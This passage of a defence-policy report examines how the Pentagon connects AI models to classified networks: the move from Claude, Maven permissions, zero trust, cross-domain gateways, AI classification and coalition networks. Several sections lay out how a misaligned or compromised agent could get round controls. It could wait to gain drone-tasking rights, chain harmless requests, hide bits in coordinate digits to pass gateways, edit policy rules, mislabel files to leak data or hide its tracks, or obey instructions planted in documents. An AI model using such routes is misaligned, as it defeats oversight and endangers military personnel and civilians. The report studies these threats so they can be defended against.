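On September 10 Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, said the department had moved all of its Maven and Palantir work off Claude "months ago". But the move was only about 90 percent complete across all classified systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days had run out on September 2. By early October the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre (*El Pentágono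 deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026). A week later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir has a commercial interest in saying so because it advertises a platform that works with many models.

MSS now offers OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either, though popularity and speed don't measure how often a model makes mistakes about targets.

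The length of the changeover matters for safety because the Pentagon would want to cut off a model found to be misaligned within minutes. An administrator could probably block the model's connection that quickly, but staff would then lose every function that relied on it until a replacement was ready. Preparing a replacement took months in 2026, although the department presumably would have moved faster in an emergency.

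### How a platform connects a model

A trained language model is a very large file of numbers. To use one on a classified network, the military installs the file on servers in a cloud data center that it has approved for classified data. The model receives only what other software sends it, so it cannot browse the network.

Suppose an officer using MSS asks which bridges near a river crossing could carry tanks. The platform finds relevant records and sends them to the model with the question and a list of tools. A tool is software that does one thing, such as searching a database or requesting a photograph from a drone. The model replies with an answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the platform should check the permissions, run the tool and send back the result. This loop may repeat dozens of times before an answer reaches the officer or another program in a workflow.

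Most of a model's access to data and tools belongs to the platform, so it stays in place when the model changes. ChatGPT and Grok probably took over many of the data connections and tools that engineers had set up for Claude. If so, an administrator who had judged a tool safe for Claude to use would need to test it again, because another model might use it more often or misread the result.

A classified network also separates a model from the company that made it. On the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had a simpler monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. This separation protects military secrets and prevents a company from interfering in an operation, but it also means the Pentagon has less help from the people who know the model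 best in noticing if it behaves strangely.

Secure servers are in short supply. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, told Harper that the department can't use commercial data centers to train a model on classified data. The department has asked Congress to fund government-owned centers and smaller portable ones for units in the field. Until those are built, the shortage may limit how many agents the military can run at once.

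### Threads, Agent Studio and Logic

Palantir documents that CSIS reviewed describe three language-model tools in MSS. They involve people to different degrees.

Maven Threads analyzes documents that users upload. An officer could upload an 80-page engineering survey and ask about the bridges. A wrong answer may mislead him, but he knows it came from an AI and can check it against the survey.

Maven Agent Studio lets staff use assistants that have access to their organization's own information and tools. An assistant might look up a bridge in a database, find the nearest drone and send it to take a picture, but it can give such orders only if someone has given it a tool for doing so. In an example that Palantir published in March 2026, an agent received detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps, which a person would still have to act on.

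Maven Logic lets users build, test and release functions without writing code. A function is a saved procedure that other software can run. One might read every incoming report, pick out any mention of a bridge and record its condition on the shared map. If staff set it to run automatically, it would do this without anyone asking a question, and perhaps without anyone reading the answer. At 500 reports a day and an error rate of 2 percent, it would put ten false entries on the map daily. These would look like ordinary map data, without the warning that comes with a chatbot's reply.

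Building functions without code lets the people who understand a job automate it themselves. It also lets far more people create automated procedures, all of which an administrator has to track. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has said publicly how many such functions MSS runs, or whether any can change a target record without a person's approval.

### What is known about their permissions

Public evidence supports two levels of permission for Claude in MSS, read and recommend. Claude sorted intelligence and helped prioritize targets. No public account describes it sending a task to a unit or a weapon. But the list of tools its assistants could use is not public, so outsiders can't rule out some ability to task, such as requesting surveillance. Even less is known about ChatGPT and Grok, which replaced Claude more recently.

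Accounts conflict on whether GenAI.mil users could build AI agents. In September 2026 an official told Vincent that the site had no API to let other programs use its models. The official could not build agents there or connect it to an email inbox. Yet in July the GenAI.mil task force had trained sailors at Pearl Harbor to build AI agents. The feature may have been open to only some users, or the trainers may have used "agent" to mean a chatbot with saved instructions. If the official was right, a person still had to copy each answer into another system and might catch an error while doing so.

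GenAI.mil could still influence decisions. Another official had told staff not to bring in any work they hadn't run through AI at least once, so even a model with no permission to change anything could affect every document that reached that official's desk.

In the Army's NGC2 network, the 4th Infantry Division has trained AI models to review sensor data and nominate targets. According to Heininger, the commander looks at the information and decides whether to order a fire mission. As the Army describes it, the models are allowed only to recommend targets. The Army does not say whether they are language models or simpler programs that recognize images.

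The "targeting agents" that the CDAO was planning may go furthest. The term could describe an agent that only gathers evidence about a building, or one that matches the building with an aircraft and drafts the order to strike. There is no public list of the agents' tools, and the office has become less open in other ways too. Vincent reported in November 2026 that its redesigned website names only two of its leaders.

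### One model or several

Michael admitted that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and promised that it would never happen again. He later gave a reason for avoiding dependence on one vendor that was unrelated to the dispute with Anthropic. He said the leading model changes every month or even every week, so a military tied to one company could be stuck with a model that had fallen behind.

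Safety is another reason to have more than one model. If every command relies on the same model and an enemy finds a phrase that makes the model ignore certain vehicles, that phrase will work against every command. A second model might not share the flaw, and staff could switch to it.

But each new model may have flaws of its own. Suppose that any model has a 5 percent chance of containing a serious hidden flaw, independent of the others. If all commands use one model, there is a 5 percent chance that all of them are exposed. If three models each serve a third of the commands, the chance that at least one model is flawed rises to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, but the chance that all three are flawed is only 0.05³, or one in 8,000. On average, 5 percent of the commands are exposed in both cases. Using three models is probably better for an armed force that has to keep fighting, because it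 makes a total failure much less likely, even though a partial one becomes more likely.

The trade-off gets worse if every command can use all three models. An intruder could then look for a flawed one, and the 14 percent chance that at least one is flawed would apply to the whole force. Flaws in real models are also not independent, because companies train them on much of the same text with similar methods. A trick that works on one may work on the others, so the chance of a shared flaw is higher than one in 8,000.

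Vetting several models also takes more work than vetting one. A command with 40 assistants and functions would have 40 combinations to test with one model and 120 with three. If each model had four new versions a year, the command would need 160 tests a year with one model and 480 with three. The Army could add still more, because it wants soldiers to be able to fine-tune models in the field by training the models further on a unit's own data. A fine-tuned model may behave differently from the version the Army approved.

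The Pentagon could get much of the benefit with less testing if it assigned one tested model to each function and kept a second as a backup. Where a mistake could kill someone, the second model could also check the first one's answers. Michael has described users choosing among models by mission. That gives them the best model for each job, but it also comes closest to letting one bad model reach everyone.

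Adding models would not protect the Pentagon from a mistake in the platform that connects them. If an administrator gave an assistant a tool it shouldn't have, Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would all be able to use it.

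## Machine identity and zero trust for AI agents

An administrator can limit what an AI component does only if the network can identify the program making each request. Officers prove their identity with a card and a PIN, but a non-person entity (a program, device or agent with its own network identity) needs another method.

### From the perimeter to zero trust

Older networks put most of their defenses at the edge. A firewall and a login page keep strangers out, but anyone who gets past them can try to connect to most of the machines inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares this to an airport, where passengers go through security once and are then trusted anywhere in the boarding area.

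Security specialists use the term "lateral movement" for moving from one machine to another inside a network. If an intruder takes over a program that sorts drone video in a headquarters with 50 systems, he can try to get into the other 49 from inside the network, where there are few defenses. A misaligned AI wouldn't have to break in, because an administrator would have installed it there.

Zero trust drops the assumption that whatever is inside the network is safe. "We are assuming that a network is already compromised," Randy Resnick, then director of the Pentagon's zero-trust office, said in an article from the Defense Department's chief information officer. At an airport, this would mean checking every passenger's boarding pass again at each gate. According to Rose and colleagues, the Defense Department published a similar plan, called "black core", before the analyst John Kindervag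 coined the term "zero trust".

### One request, step by step

Suppose an officer planning a river crossing asks an AI agent whether a bridge can carry tanks, and the agent needs a secret engineering report from a database. In NIST's design, the agent can reach the database only through a gateway called a policy enforcement point. It sends the gateway its request and a credential that identifies it.

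The gateway forwards the request to a policy engine, the software that decides whether to allow it. The engine checks that the credential is genuine and that the agent may read this kind of report. It also checks the device, for example whether the agent's server runs approved, up-to-date software. It compares the report's label with the rules for secret engineering data. Finally, it checks context such as the time, the agent's recent behavior and any warnings about current attacks.

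The engine logs its decision. If it approves the request, a program called the policy administrator tells the gateway to open a connection, and the agent reads the report. To read from another database, the agent has to go through the checks again. The policy administrator can also close a connection, for instance if a scan finds malicious software on the agent's server.

How precisely a gateway can control access depends on where it is. Rose and colleagues describe designs in which one gateway guards a whole data center, sometimes because old databases can't work with gateways of their own. An agent that gets through may see resources it has no right to use. Similarly, a gateway at the login page of the Maven Smart System (MSS) could confirm only that an agent may use MSS. Rules inside the platform would have to determine which objects the agent could read or change.

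The checks also depend on accurate labels. The Army wants to use attribute-based rules in its NGC2 network, but Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, its senior communications officer, was still asking at a conference how to "tag, and label that data", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. If a report has no label, the policy engine can't determine which rule applies, so it must either refuse the request, which might delay an operation, or grant it and risk disclosing a secret.

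### How a program proves its identity

The usual method is a certificate. A program creates two linked keys, which are very long numbers, and keeps one secret. A trusted service called a certificate authority then signs a certificate stating that the other key, the public one, belongs to that program. When the program connects to a database, the database sends it a random number. The program signs the number with its secret key, and the database checks the signature with the public key. A copy of the certificate alone isn't enough to pass this check, but someone who stole the secret key would pass it until the authority revoked the certificate and the database received notice of the revocation.

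A certificate may last a year or more, while a token, a signed pass for a particular job, may last only minutes. A credential stolen at a random moment has on average half its life left, which is six months for a one-year certificate and five minutes for a ten-minute token. But a thief who controls the program's server may be able to keep requesting new tokens. A misaligned agent could do the same, because it is the program the tokens are meant for.

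The credential should also show whom the agent is acting for. A token for the bridge question could name the officer, the agent and the report, grant read-only access, and expire after ten minutes. The log should record both the officer and the agent, so that investigators can tell the agent's actions from the officer's and see who asked for the report.

NIST is considering how to adapt existing identity and authorization standards to AI agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists several candidates, including OAuth, which issues tokens that give a program limited rights, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity. The draft consists largely of questions, including how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how to keep agents from tampering with their own logs.

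The draft drew more than 600 responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft's proposed demonstration project was still being planned in November 2026. NIST's standards also don't bind national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems adopt them. The Pentagon is already introducing agents, so it will have to answer many of these questions before NIST does.

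### What AI agents change

AI agents, like ordinary programs, have certificates. An administrator usually knows what an ordinary program will request, but an agent chooses its own steps. Booth and colleagues ask how to give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

Agents are also easy to copy. If a headquarters runs 200 copies under one identity, the log records all their activity as that of a single program. If one copy misbehaves, an administrator can't revoke the shared certificate without cutting off all 200, including any that are watching for missile launches. Giving each copy its own identity solves this problem but weakens limits on volume. If each identity may read 20 reports an hour, the 200 copies can together read 4,000, so the administrator also needs a limit for the whole group.

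An agent may start other agents. Suppose an officer is allowed to read 60 data sources and gives a planning agent access to ten of them. The planning agent then starts a helper to search satellite images and gives it access to two of those ten. If each agent can pass on only the rights it holds, access can't grow along the chain.

The rule fails if the helper logs in with a service account that has broader access, because the helper could then fetch data that the officer isn't allowed to see, which is known as the confused deputy problem. The helper's credential therefore has to list the whole chain, from officer to planner to helper, and the policy engine has to check that chain. The helper's rights should also end when the planner's do. Otherwise an administrator could shut down the planner and leave its helpers running.

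Requests that are harmless one at a time can be dangerous together. Suppose an agent schedules maintenance at an air base with four radars. The rules allow it to take a radar offline, send a launcher to the workshop or postpone a delivery of interceptors, and each request comes from the right agent on an approved server. But if the agent takes all four radars offline on the same night, the base has no radar to detect an attack.

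A policy engine that uses past behavior might flag four shutdowns in one night. This would be harder with a new agent, which would have no record of normal behavior for comparison. A simpler safeguard would be a rule about the base itself, such as keeping at least three radars on no matter who asks, but somebody has to think of every such rule in advance.

The same problem arises when an agent reads data, because it can learn more from several sources together than from any one of them. Labeling each source doesn't settle how to judge the sensitivity of the combined data or whether the agent's user may see the result, which are both questions that Booth and colleagues raise.

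### The 2027 deadline

The Pentagon's first zero-trust strategy, adopted in October 2022, sets goals but leaves the design of networks to later work (DoD, 2022). Its roadmap lists 152 activities, 91 of which make up the "target level" that the department expects to reach in fiscal year 2027, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters*. The remaining 61, for the "advanced level", are due by fiscal year 2032, according to SC Media's *Updated Pentagon zero trust strategy release imminent*.

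The deadline for the target level is September 30, 2027. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* lists moving users onto modern identity systems, installing new gateways, and microsegmentation among the activities the service considers most important. Microsegmentation, which divides a network into small zones with a checkpoint for each, does the most to stop lateral movement.

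By February 2025 the department's 58 components had completed 14 percent of the target-level activities. Colonel Gary Kipe, the zero-trust office's chief of staff, said they were "not anywhere close to being done", the U.S. Army reported. This appears to be the latest percentage the Pentagon has published. The components had taken about 28 months to get that far, averaging half a percentage point a month. To finish the rest in the remaining 31 months, they would need to average 2.8 points a month, more than five times as fast. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because early work often goes into planning and buying equipment, and many activities may then finish together.

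Fully meeting the 2027 zero-trust deadline would still leave large gaps, because it covers only unclassified and secret information technology, according to slides by Resnick (2025). The slides give a tentative date of fiscal year 2030 for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps and generators. The DoD Inspector General (2025) found that the zero-trust office had not finished its policies for weapon systems, although a 2021 law required them. The office planned to extend its strategy to weapons in an update due around March 2026. Meeting the 2027 deadline could therefore protect the database where an AI picks a target but not the launcher that fires at it.

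The department is also still replacing its identity system, and in November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) asked companies to propose a prototype. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the existing system can't evaluate facts about a user as they change. This makes the check on context difficult, because an officer's duties may change during the day. The hub that connects different services' identity systems also suffers from "severe latency", and a commander under attack might tell staff to bypass a check that makes them wait.

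DISA must provide a department-wide system for networks up to the secret level by September 2027. Companies had until November 30, 2026, to submit proposals, which leaves about ten months to choose one, build it and move users over. Civilian agencies are struggling with zero trust too. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026) found that only five of 22 had fully addressed the planning guidance that the auditors checked. Officials blamed shortages of staff and money, among other things.

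The people who run these networks will also need training. Harper (2026), in *DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization to prepare for new era*, quoted DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, as saying it was "a dream" to expect a combatant command to operate a complex zero-trust network without training. Attacks are already happening before the deadline. Stone and Satter (2026), in *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, reported in November that a breach of the Air Force's main cloud platform could expose tactical, personnel and logistics data. Experts told Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust*, that zero trust is a moving target rather than an end state.

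### Certificates that need another test

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has evaluated the service that issues the department's certificates, including those for workstations, web servers and other devices. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E had earlier rated the part for non-person entities "not survivable" against moderately capable cyber attackers. The program office later dealt with all but one of the problems, but it did not run another operational cyber test of the machine certificates before the National Security Agency, which developed the service, declared it fully deployed in April 2025.

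The repairs may well have worked, but the details are classified, and without a new test nobody has shown that they would withstand a realistic attack. This matters for AI because an intruder who could obtain or forge a machine's certificate could pose as that machine. If the department gives agents certificates from the same service, the intruder could also pose as an agent, and the policy engine would give the intruder the real agent's permissions.

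Testers know even less about the systems that use these certificates. In fiscal year 2025, DISA did not fund any operational testing of its identity services, and it does not plan to fund such tests of the hubs that link them. Congress had told the department to set up a formal acquisition program for identity management, but officials used a waiver to avoid doing so. DOT&E recommended realistic cyber tests and a test plan for every funded project in this modernization effort. A failure in these shared services could affect many networks at once.

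### An authorized agent with bad aims

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. Stanton told Harper that the Pentagon doesn't need special defenses against models that go rogue, because "it doesn't matter if it was intentional or not". The same defenses keep an AI system out of a network in both cases.

Stanton is largely right about an AI trying to get in, but an agent in MSS already has an account. If it submits a change to a bridge's record, zero trust can confirm that the request comes from that agent and that the rules allow it, but not whether the change is meant to correct a mistake or mislead a tank commander. Rose and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for people. A malicious employee in human resources may still be able to open the employee database because the job requires it.

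Defenders of zero trust can reply that no security system has been able to verify a human officer's intentions either, and that narrow, expiring access rights still reduce the damage. An agent allowed to edit only bridge records in one region can't relabel a school in another. Microsegmentation could also keep some of the damage inside one unit. Stanton wants commanders to be free to take risks with data in their own areas, but wants anything they send to the wider secret network to pass through a security device. That device might stop malicious code but miss a false report about a bridge, which could look like any other report.

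Expiring rights help less against a misaligned agent that is willing to wait. If an agent does 40 jobs a day, and one job in 100 requires permission to send a drone, it will get that permission about once every two and a half days. Still, it would then have one drone for a few minutes, and an officer would be expecting a particular photograph. With a permanent right to task every drone, it could send the whole fleet at any time. The defenders' reply is therefore a good reason to adopt zero trust, provided that nobody treats a valid credential as evidence of good intentions.

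The protection would be much weaker if an agent could change the rules. Stanton says the department must automate changes to its networks and use agents for cyber defense, or it will fall behind attackers who use AI. But anyone who can edit the policy engine's rules may be able to grant access to almost anything it protects, and Rose and colleagues warn that an attacker might trick a security agent into doing so. The department could let such an agent remove access by itself but require a person to approve any increase. Even then, a mistaken agent could cut an air-defense battery off from its radars during an attack. Stanton asked his audience to imagine the effects of automating a change on their current networks, and said the department would have to simplify those networks first.

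## Gateways between classification levels

A zero-trust check determines whether an AI agent may open a record on its own network, but not whether the agent's output can leave that network. The American military keeps unclassified, secret and top-secret data on separate networks. Information is secret if its disclosure could seriously damage national security, and top secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. If one network held both, a single software flaw could expose top-secret files to everyone with a secret clearance. When the networks are separate, an intruder on one must also find a way across to the other.

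Some data still has to move between networks of different classification levels. For example, an artillery unit on the secret network can't fire at a launcher that appears only on top-secret screens. The official route is a cross-domain solution, a controlled gateway that moves data between the networks. People with top-secret access can also carry information out themselves, as some insiders have done.

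### No reading up, no writing down

In the early 1970s the Air Force paid the MITRE Corporation, a research organization, to work out what would make a shared computer secure. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, defined a compromise as unauthorized access to information. They gave every running program and every file a security level. Under their model's two main rules, a program may not read a file above its own level, and it may not copy what it reads from one file into another at a lower level. The second rule, which they called the *-property (pronounced "star property"), guards against programs more than people, because a loyal officer with the right clearance may still run a program with hidden instructions to copy his files.

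In *Secure Computer Systems*, a later volume of the same work, Bell (1974) worked out what these rules allow a program to do at any one moment. With two levels, the result fits in a small table.

| | Secret file | Top-secret file |
|---|---|---|
| Program running at secret | Read and change | Add to it without reading it |
| Program running at top secret | Read only | Read and change |

Real labels also include categories, such as the name of a project, and a program can read a file only if it has a high enough level and every category on the file. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* describes a military scheme with four levels and eight categories, which allow 4 × 2⁸ = 1,024 labels, of which the military used 21. A report that combines sources must carry the highest level and every category of its sources. If an AI agent summarizes a top-secret file from one project and a secret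 file from another, the summary is therefore top secret and carries both categories, so perhaps only a few people may open it.

The agent can't avoid this by promising to leave out the sensitive parts. Sandhu explains that without knowledge of what a program does internally, a secure system must assume that anything the program reads may end up in anything it writes. That assumption fits a language model, since nobody can fully inspect how it arrives at an answer.

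Both rules protect secrecy but not accuracy. In Sandhu's example of a missile, secrecy means keeping the enemy from learning the target coordinates, and integrity means keeping the enemy from changing them. In the table, a program running at the secret level may add false coordinates to a top-secret file without breaking either rule. In the 1970s, Kenneth Biba proposed reversing the rules to protect integrity, so that a program could not read data less trustworthy than itself. But an intelligence analyst who followed the reversed rules strictly would have to ignore most information from the outside world.

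### Three types of gateway

An access solution lets someone view several networks from one terminal. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Pentagon briefing (Adam, 2024), explains that it sends keystrokes and mouse movements down to the lower network and a picture of the screen back up, but no files cross. The military has deployed more access solutions than any other type of cross domain solution. They would need to be reassessed if an AI agent operated the terminal, because keystrokes do travel downward. A person would need hours to retype a top-secret report into an unclassified window, and a colleague might notice, whereas an agent controlling the keyboard might need seconds.

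A transfer solution moves files or messages, in one direction or both, and filters them on the way. The sender and receiver can each be a person or a machine. A multilevel system stores data with different labels in one database and shows each user only what that user is allowed to see. It usually works with a transfer solution that can change a label. The New Zealand government's security manual, published by the country's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, lists the same three types.

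These gateways differ from ordinary firewalls, which connect networks of the same level and block unwanted traffic between them. In an earlier version of his briefing, Adam describes a firewall as closing doors that are normally open, and a cross-domain solution as opening doors that are normally closed. The military also puts gateways in satellites, aircraft, ships and ground vehicles, and Adam counts a vehicle's internal data network as a separate security domain. An AI on a command network might therefore have to get a message through a gateway to reach a weapon's controls.

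### One message through a transfer gateway

An analyst on the top-secret network has found an enemy missile launcher in satellite images and wants to warn an artillery unit on the secret network. She writes a message with four fields (target type, latitude, longitude and time) and does not mention the satellite. The steps vary between gateways, but a cautious design might handle her message as follows.

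The gateway first checks the format. It rejects the message if the latitude is 95 degrees or if there is a fifth field. A content filter then searches for malicious code and forbidden terms, such as the satellite's code name. Filters work best on short, fixed fields. In free text, the analyst could reveal a lot about the satellite without naming it, for example by mentioning that it saw the launcher through thick cloud.

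Next, the gateway compares the message's label with the policy for this connection, which might admit only messages marked "secret" or lower. The policy may also require an officer to read the message and approve its release. The message then crosses a data diode, hardware that carries signals in one direction only, often with a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other. An intruder on the secret network can't use the diode to reach the top-secret one, and the analyst can't get a receipt through it. Owl Cyber Defense's *Owl’s XD Bridge ST™ Achieves National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office* (2025) announces that a gateway with a built-in diode passed the government's laboratory tests. On the far side, software delivers the message to the artillery unit as an ordinary secret report.

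The filter, the label check and the diode all keep secrets from leaking. If the analyst mistook a fuel truck for a launcher when she read the image, her message will still pass all three. Only the officer might ask her how she identified the vehicle.

Such a release is an exception to the rule against writing down. Bell allowed trustworthy programs to break the rule, but only after someone had shown that they would not leak. Testers can attempt to show this for a gateway because its job is narrow. Nobody can yet show it for a large language model, which is a good reason to keep the model on one side of the gateway rather than in the filter.

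### Who sets the requirements

The National Cross Domain Strategy and Management Office, part of the National Security Agency (NSA), writes the security requirements for gateways and oversees their testing. Its program for improving gateways is called "Raise the Bar", according to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*. The detailed standards are on government websites that the public can't open. The latest version named in public appears to be the 2021 Raise the Bar Baseline Release, version 4.1, dated July 11, 2022. Adam listed it in October 2024 but said the office updates the requirements every year, so a newer version probably exists.

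The office also keeps a list of approved products, likewise called a baseline, and the military may deploy only gateways on that list. A laboratory tests each new product and any later change to it. After installation, inspectors test the gateway again on site, and officials renew its approval every year. Adam estimated that building a new gateway takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *CDS101 Fact Sheet* (2021) explains that engineers can write new filters when an existing gateway can't handle a new kind of data. AI developers release new models far more often than every two to five years, so commands will feel pressure to fit new kinds of AI output through filters designed for other data.

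On June 12, 2026, President Trump rescinded and replaced the two directives that had given the office its powers. The White House's *National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026) keeps the NSA director in charge of testing gateways and of setting their requirements through an interagency committee. It also covers ways of separating classification levels "on the same system". Such designs could be cheaper than separate networks, but they would depend more on flawless software. The committee had 90 days to review all its policies and up to 90 more to revise them, so some of the rules may be changing now.

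Officials are also pressing units to give up their local gateways and use shared ones run by central providers, including DISA and cloud companies. Central providers can monitor gateways better and repair them faster. But a flaw in a shared gateway would affect every unit that relied on it, and Adam lists gateways as a "high value target".

Until recently, some DISA software developers moved files between unclassified and classified networks by a slow method, burning them onto CDs and carrying them across the room. A gateway run by Amazon's cloud division now transfers the files for them, according to *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025).

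### What an AI could send down or up

An AI component on the top-secret network may read data from every lower level, provided a gateway has transferred that data to the top-secret network. It could combine an unclassified shipping record, a secret patrol report and a top-secret intercept. But everything it writes starts out as top secret, and it can release to lower levels only what the gateway allows through. If the gateway accepts only four short fields, for example, the AI can't send a document.

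It could still hide a little information in permitted data. Latitude and longitude with five decimal places locate a point to within about a meter. If the artillery unit needs only the nearest hundred meters, the last two digits of each number are free to carry something else. Four spare digits give 10,000 combinations, or about 13 bits per message. At 500 messages a day, that is roughly 6,600 bits, or 830 characters, enough for a long paragraph. Someone on the secret network would have to know where to look. The gateway could destroy the hidden text by rounding each coordinate to three decimal places, but then a weapon that needs an exact position could not use the data.

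An AI on a lower network can read much less, but it may influence higher networks more than its position suggests. Commands want reports to flow up, and secrecy gives them no reason to stop one. A gateway may catch a virus in a file from the unclassified network, but if an AI there has labeled a school as a weapons depot, the record will look normal. Analysts on the secret and top-secret networks might each see the record and take the other's copy as confirmation. If a note of the original source stayed attached to the record at every level, they could see that they were both relying on one AI.

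An enemy could use the same route by planting instructions in a public document that is then passed up to an AI agent on the top-secret network. If the agent obeyed them, the gateway would make it hard to send secrets back. But the gateway would not stop the agent from changing records or giving bad advice on the top-secret network, where the most sensitive decisions may depend on it.

### When one platform runs on every network

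The Maven Smart System (MSS) runs on all three networks and removes many of the barriers between databases on each, so the gateway at the edge of a network may be the main barrier to an AI with broad permissions. When a command connects more databases to the secret version of MSS, it also increases how much a single harmful message from a lower-classification network could affect.

The gateway can't stop a flaw that several copies of a model share, because each copy already contains it. If the secret and top-secret networks both run a model that mistakes fuel trucks for launchers, an officer who checks one copy's answer against the other's could become falsely confident in it.

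### AI that manages classification

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot program that will use AI to help classify military information. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that a small deployment was to begin within six months. The pilot uses an Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). By late November the department was rolling out the system, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). The Pentagon did not immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use.

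If the pilot succeeds, Feinberg wants ACME to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. An original decision is the first ruling that a type of information, such as the range of a new radar, is secret. Only specially designated officials have had the authority to make one. The phrase could mean a library of decisions that those officials still make, with AI to help people find the right one. It could also mean that AI makes some of the decisions, which would be a much larger transfer of authority.

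There is a good case for some automation. In a notice to industry in August, officials described a manual process with high error rates, outdated documents and frequent over-classification. They also reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. One reviewer spending two minutes on each page and working 2,000 hours a year would need more than 2,300 years to clear it. Feinberg blames wrong classifications for trapping data in separate systems. Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Lawrence that concerns about over-classification are justified. A needlessly high label can keep information from a unit or an ally that needs it.

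But a gateway relies on labels. If ACME marks a top-secret report as secret, the label check will let it through, and only the content filter or a human reviewer could stop it. An error rate of one in a thousand across 140 million pages would produce 140,000 wrong labels. People may well make more errors than that, and the pilot should measure both the AI's error rate and theirs. The AI's mistakes could be harder to find if they all follow one pattern, and an enemy who discovered the pattern would know what kind of secret to look for on the lower network.

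The Bell-LaPadula rules offer no protection here, because they take the labels as given. McLean (1987) illustrated this with an imaginary computer called System Z, which responds to any request for a file by lowering everything to the lowest level and then granting the request. System Z obeys both rules but lets anyone read any file. McLean added that a ban on changing labels would be too restrictive to be practical, so security depends on who may change them and why.

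A misaligned AI that controlled classification labels could misuse them in two ways. It could label sensitive information too low, so that the gateway delivered it to a network where an accomplice could read it. It could also label information too high. If it marked an analyst's note about a playground beside a suspected depot as top secret, planners on the secret network might never see the note. It could also hide evidence of its own behavior this way from investigators without the right clearance. A rule that let the AI raise labels but not lower them would therefore prevent the leaks but still let it hide information.

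Releasing many individually harmless pages can also reveal a secret. A port visit, a fuel order and a canceled holiday might together give away the date of an operation. Wallin warned that automation could speed up such disclosures. An AI that judged one page at a time would miss the combination, as a person would. But more AI might help here. A thousand documents form 499,500 pairs, far too many for a reviewer to compare, but a program could search them for dangerous combinations before release.

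Wallin also asked whether someone would catch a sensitive document that the system had misclassified and shared. The department would be more likely to catch such a mistake if the AI that wrote a report never classified it, and if officials regularly classified a random sample of documents without seeing the AI's answers. The published accounts of the pilot don't mention either safeguard.

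## Coalition networks and allied programs

Gateways between secret and top-secret networks connect parts of one military. A coalition also needs connections between countries, and each country wants to decide what it sends and accepts.

Coalition members usually connect their networks through a federation, which NATO defines as an association in which each participant keeps control of its own capabilities while following requirements that all of them agreed to beforehand. If German, Polish and American brigades defending the same border all used one system, a single administrator could give an AI component an account that worked in all three. In a federation, the AI would need accounts from three administrators. Without a German account, an AI in the American brigade would have only the information about the German brigade that Germany chose to send.

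### How a country joins

Federated Mission Networking (FMN) is NATO's framework for building federated networks. It grew out of the Afghanistan Mission Network, which connected coalition forces there from 2010. All 32 NATO members and 11 other countries now take part. They agree on rules and standards in peacetime so that they can quickly set up a "mission network" for an operation or exercise and close it afterward.

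To join Federated Mission Networking, a country first applies to become an affiliate. It doesn't have to belong to NATO. The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, approved Ukraine's application, according to Odessa Journal's *Ukraine has become a full-fledged participant in the Federated Mission Networking initiative*. An affiliate promises to keep its forces compatible with the common standards, but becoming an affiliate does not by itself connect a country to any mission network.

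The country then adapts its equipment to standards that the affiliates issue in batches called spirals. They approved Spiral 6 in November 2025 and hope to meet it by 2030. It contains 53 sets of instructions and refers to more than 400 standards. Adapting can take years. Hayhurst's *Federated Mission Network Preparing for Sweden* reports that Sweden announced in 2016 that it wanted to join the affiliates, and that NATO engineers were still making its networks fully compatible after it finished its NATO accession talks in 2022.

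The countries then test their systems together, which NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) lists among FMN's main functions. A test might reveal that Polish software misreads the format of German position reports, but it would not show whether the reported positions were wrong.

When an operation begins, a lead country or organization sets up core services such as email, chat and a shared map. An American colonel told AFCEA that planners wanted these services running on "day zero", when the first deployment orders go out, and wanted partners to join within weeks instead of months. Each partner follows written instructions for joining, membership and exit. The exit instructions could help if an AI in one country's network started sending false data and the others had to disconnect that network.

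Countries can take part at different levels, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking*. Some bring their own network with enough services to carry out the mission, and others bring a network that lacks some of those services. A "hosted user" works on another participant's network, which avoids the expense of bringing its own but gives it less control. If a small Estonian unit were a hosted user on Germany's network, for example, German administrators would set the permissions of any AI the unit used there.

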